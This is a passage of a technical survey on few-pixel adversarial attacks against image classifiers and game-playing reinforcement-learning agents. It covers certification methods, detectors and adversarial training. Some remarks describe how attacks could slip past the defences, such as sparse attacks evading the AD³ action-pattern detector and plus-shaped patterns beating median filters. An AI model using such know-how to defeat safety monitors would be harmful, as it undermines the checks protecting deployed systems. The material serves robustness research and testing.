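| 4 | 849 | 782 | 839 |
| 5 | 740 | 375 | 641 |
| 6 | 646 | 131 | 367 |

With five pixels, successful proofs averaged 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones. Nearly all the images were 28 by 28 greyscale pictures of digits or clothes. The only test on 32 by 32 colour images used at most three pixels and proved four of five cases.

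These results also give some idea of how strongly a failed attack suggests that an image is safe. For the greyscale images, Deng and colleagues first ran σ-zero, a gradient-based few-pixel attack, and excluded the images it attacked successfully. With five pixels, at least 87% of the remaining cases were safe. The other 13% may include safe images whose verification ran out of time and images with perturbations that σ-zero missed. This is encouraging, but σ-zero had access to the networks' weights, and the networks were small and in many cases trained to resist perturbations. A failed black-box search with 400 queries is much weaker evidence of safety.

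All of these tests were on classifiers. For an agent with a short list of actions, the verifier could use the preferred action's lead over the other actions instead of the label's lead over other labels. The original DQN has about 9,200 neurons, while the largest classifier in the FocusBranch tests had 34,688, so network size need not be an obstacle. An 84 by 84 frame has 25 million pairs of pixels, fewer than the 80 million sets of three in a 28 by 28 image. A two-pixel proof may therefore be feasible, although the four values at each position in the frame stack make the bounds looser. A three-pixel proof would be much harder because the frame has over 700 times as many sets of three as the smaller image.

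### Certificates from hidden pixels

Randomised ablation gives a guarantee without analysing the network's weights. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide all but k randomly chosen pixels, classify what is left, and repeat many times. The label with the most votes wins. If an image has d pixels and an attacker alters ρ of them, the chance that a vote includes at least one altered pixel is

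Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

The other votes can't change, so the winner's share falls by at most Δ. A winner with more than ½ + Δ of the votes therefore keeps its majority. Since the system can only estimate the share from a sample of votes, the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the median guarantee was 8 pixels. In attack tests, the median image withstood changes to as many as 31. An image's true limit may lie anywhere between the certified number and the best attack's result.

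Hiding more pixels strengthens the guarantee but makes the image harder to recognise. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports figures for changes to any 25 pixels. On CIFAR-10, showing 25 pixels gave 68% accuracy and certified 13% of images. Showing 50 raised accuracy to 75% but certified none. By the formula, about 72% of votes include an altered pixel when 50 are visible, so even a unanimous result can't be certified.

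Later methods give tighter guarantees. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) describes one by Hammoudeh and Lowd that uses the winner's lead in votes. If each pixel can influence only one vote, altering a pixel cuts the lead by at most two, so altering any four pixels cannot overturn a lead of nine.

Ablation is difficult to apply to games. If an agent sees 100 of the 7,056 positions at a time and one action gets 60% of the votes, the guarantee covers changes to up to seven pixels. But any particular pixel of the ball is visible in only 1.4% of votes, so the agent would play almost blind. The guarantee also applies only to the voting system, not to the original agent.

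### Guarantees for a whole episode

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) guarantees an agent's return over an episode, but with a different limit on the perturbation. The agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. The attacker may divide the perturbation between steps in any way and react to earlier noise, as long as the square root of the sum of all squared changes is at most B.

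Kumar and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the attacker does best to spend the whole of B on one number in the first observation. This shifts one normal distribution by B. So if the agent reaches a given return with probability p when nobody interferes, it still reaches it under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Some actions may change along the way without affecting the guarantee. In Pong, the guaranteed average score was higher than an undefended agent achieved under a practical attack.

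The guarantee technically covers a few-pixel change, which also has a size B, but the bound becomes useless when so much brightness is concentrated in one place. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning one pixel white in one frame can give B = 1. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed probability then falls to 0.4%. Noise with σ = 1 would keep it at 91% but would obscure the picture. The six-frame attack on the Breakout agent could have a B of about 2.4, or 4.9 if it altered all four stacked images.

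None of these certificates gives a useful bound on the return when the limit is a number of pixels per frame. A tester can still certify a single game if the agent is deterministic and the simulator uses a fixed seed. If a complete scan shows that no one-pixel change alters the first action, the second frame will be the same with or without an attack. The tester then scans that frame, and continues this way to the end of the game. For the 535 frames of a Breakout game, this takes about four and a half days on one processor. If no scan finds a vulnerable pixel, the game is proven unaffected by any attack that changes one pixel of the stack at each step, with the same brightness in all four images. The proof fails if any frame is vulnerable, and it doesn't cover games that start differently.

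### Median filters

A 3 by 3 median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine in its neighbourhood. It removes a single white pixel on a black background, so a one-pixel search on that background scores every candidate the same. But five white pixels in a plus shape leave one white pixel after filtering. If that pixel fools the network behind the filter, the agent has a five-pixel weakness that the one-pixel search misses.

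A tester who knows about the filter can search for plus signs, using three numbers for column, row and brightness. Trying a black and a white one at every position takes about 14,000 queries. The ordinary one-pixel search should also continue near the corners of objects, where a single pixel can still change the median. The filter may be a poor choice for Atari agents because it can erase a ball only one or two pixels across. None of the agent studies in this section tested a median filter.

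### Detection and denoising

The tests of agents' defences in this section used perturbations that were either small or limited in total size, so an agent that passed them may still fail against a search that changes only a few pixels.

Tekgul and Marchal tested Visual Foresight, a defence that predicts each new frame from earlier frames and actions. If the predicted and real frames lead to sufficiently different action values, the agent acts on the prediction. The defended Pong agent won by 21 points against the fast gradient sign method, the same as without an attack, but lost by 21 against a fixed perturbation calculated from averaged gradients. Both attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.01. Neither was adapted to the defence, so a defence can stop one attack completely and still fail against another that wasn't designed to beat it.

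Their own detector, AD³, monitors the agent's actions rather than the image. It learns how often one action follows another in normal play, then raises an alarm when an episode departs too far from that pattern. It detected all five of their attacks in Pong without errors. It was less reliable in Breakout, where an attacked game often ended before the detector had recorded enough actions.

Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an attacker who knows about AD³ could interfere less often. The six-frame attack by Qu and colleagues already changes only about 1% of the actions in a normal-length game, which would probably leave the pattern of actions almost intact.

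*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence for simulated robots that read numerical sensors. One network learns to reproduce normal observations, and the system raises an alarm if any number in that network's output differs too much from the input. A second network then estimates the original observation. The paper reports that this works about as well as the best adversarial training and doesn't lower performance in normal conditions.

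On images, a detector of this kind might catch a black pixel turned white more easily than a faint change everywhere. For a fair test, the tester should send every candidate through the whole defended system and count any that triggers the alarm as a failed attack. A smoother fitness function adds a penalty that grows as the detector's score rises above the alarm threshold. Xiong and colleagues describe the randomness in their networks as a natural barrier to attacks, but it can make a search fail without removing the weakness, so the tester should average over repeated queries.

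### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes an agent to perturbations while it learns, but the protection can be narrow. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) tested agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with numerical sensors. Agents trained against one strength of perturbation coped well with that strength but much less well with weaker or stronger ones. Training with random strengths helped, and adjusting the strength to the situation helped more. The attacks used gradients and limited the total size of the perturbation, so the results don't show how such agents would respond to a few altered pixels.

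Classifiers have been trained to resist few-pixel changes. Deng and colleagues retrained one digit classifier this way and compared it with the original. The two looked equally robust at first, since no five-pixel attack was known for 70 images on the retrained network and 68 on the original. The verifier FocusBranch then proved 61 of the 70 safe, but only 47 of the 68. Retraining had made safety easier to prove, which the attack results alone barely showed.
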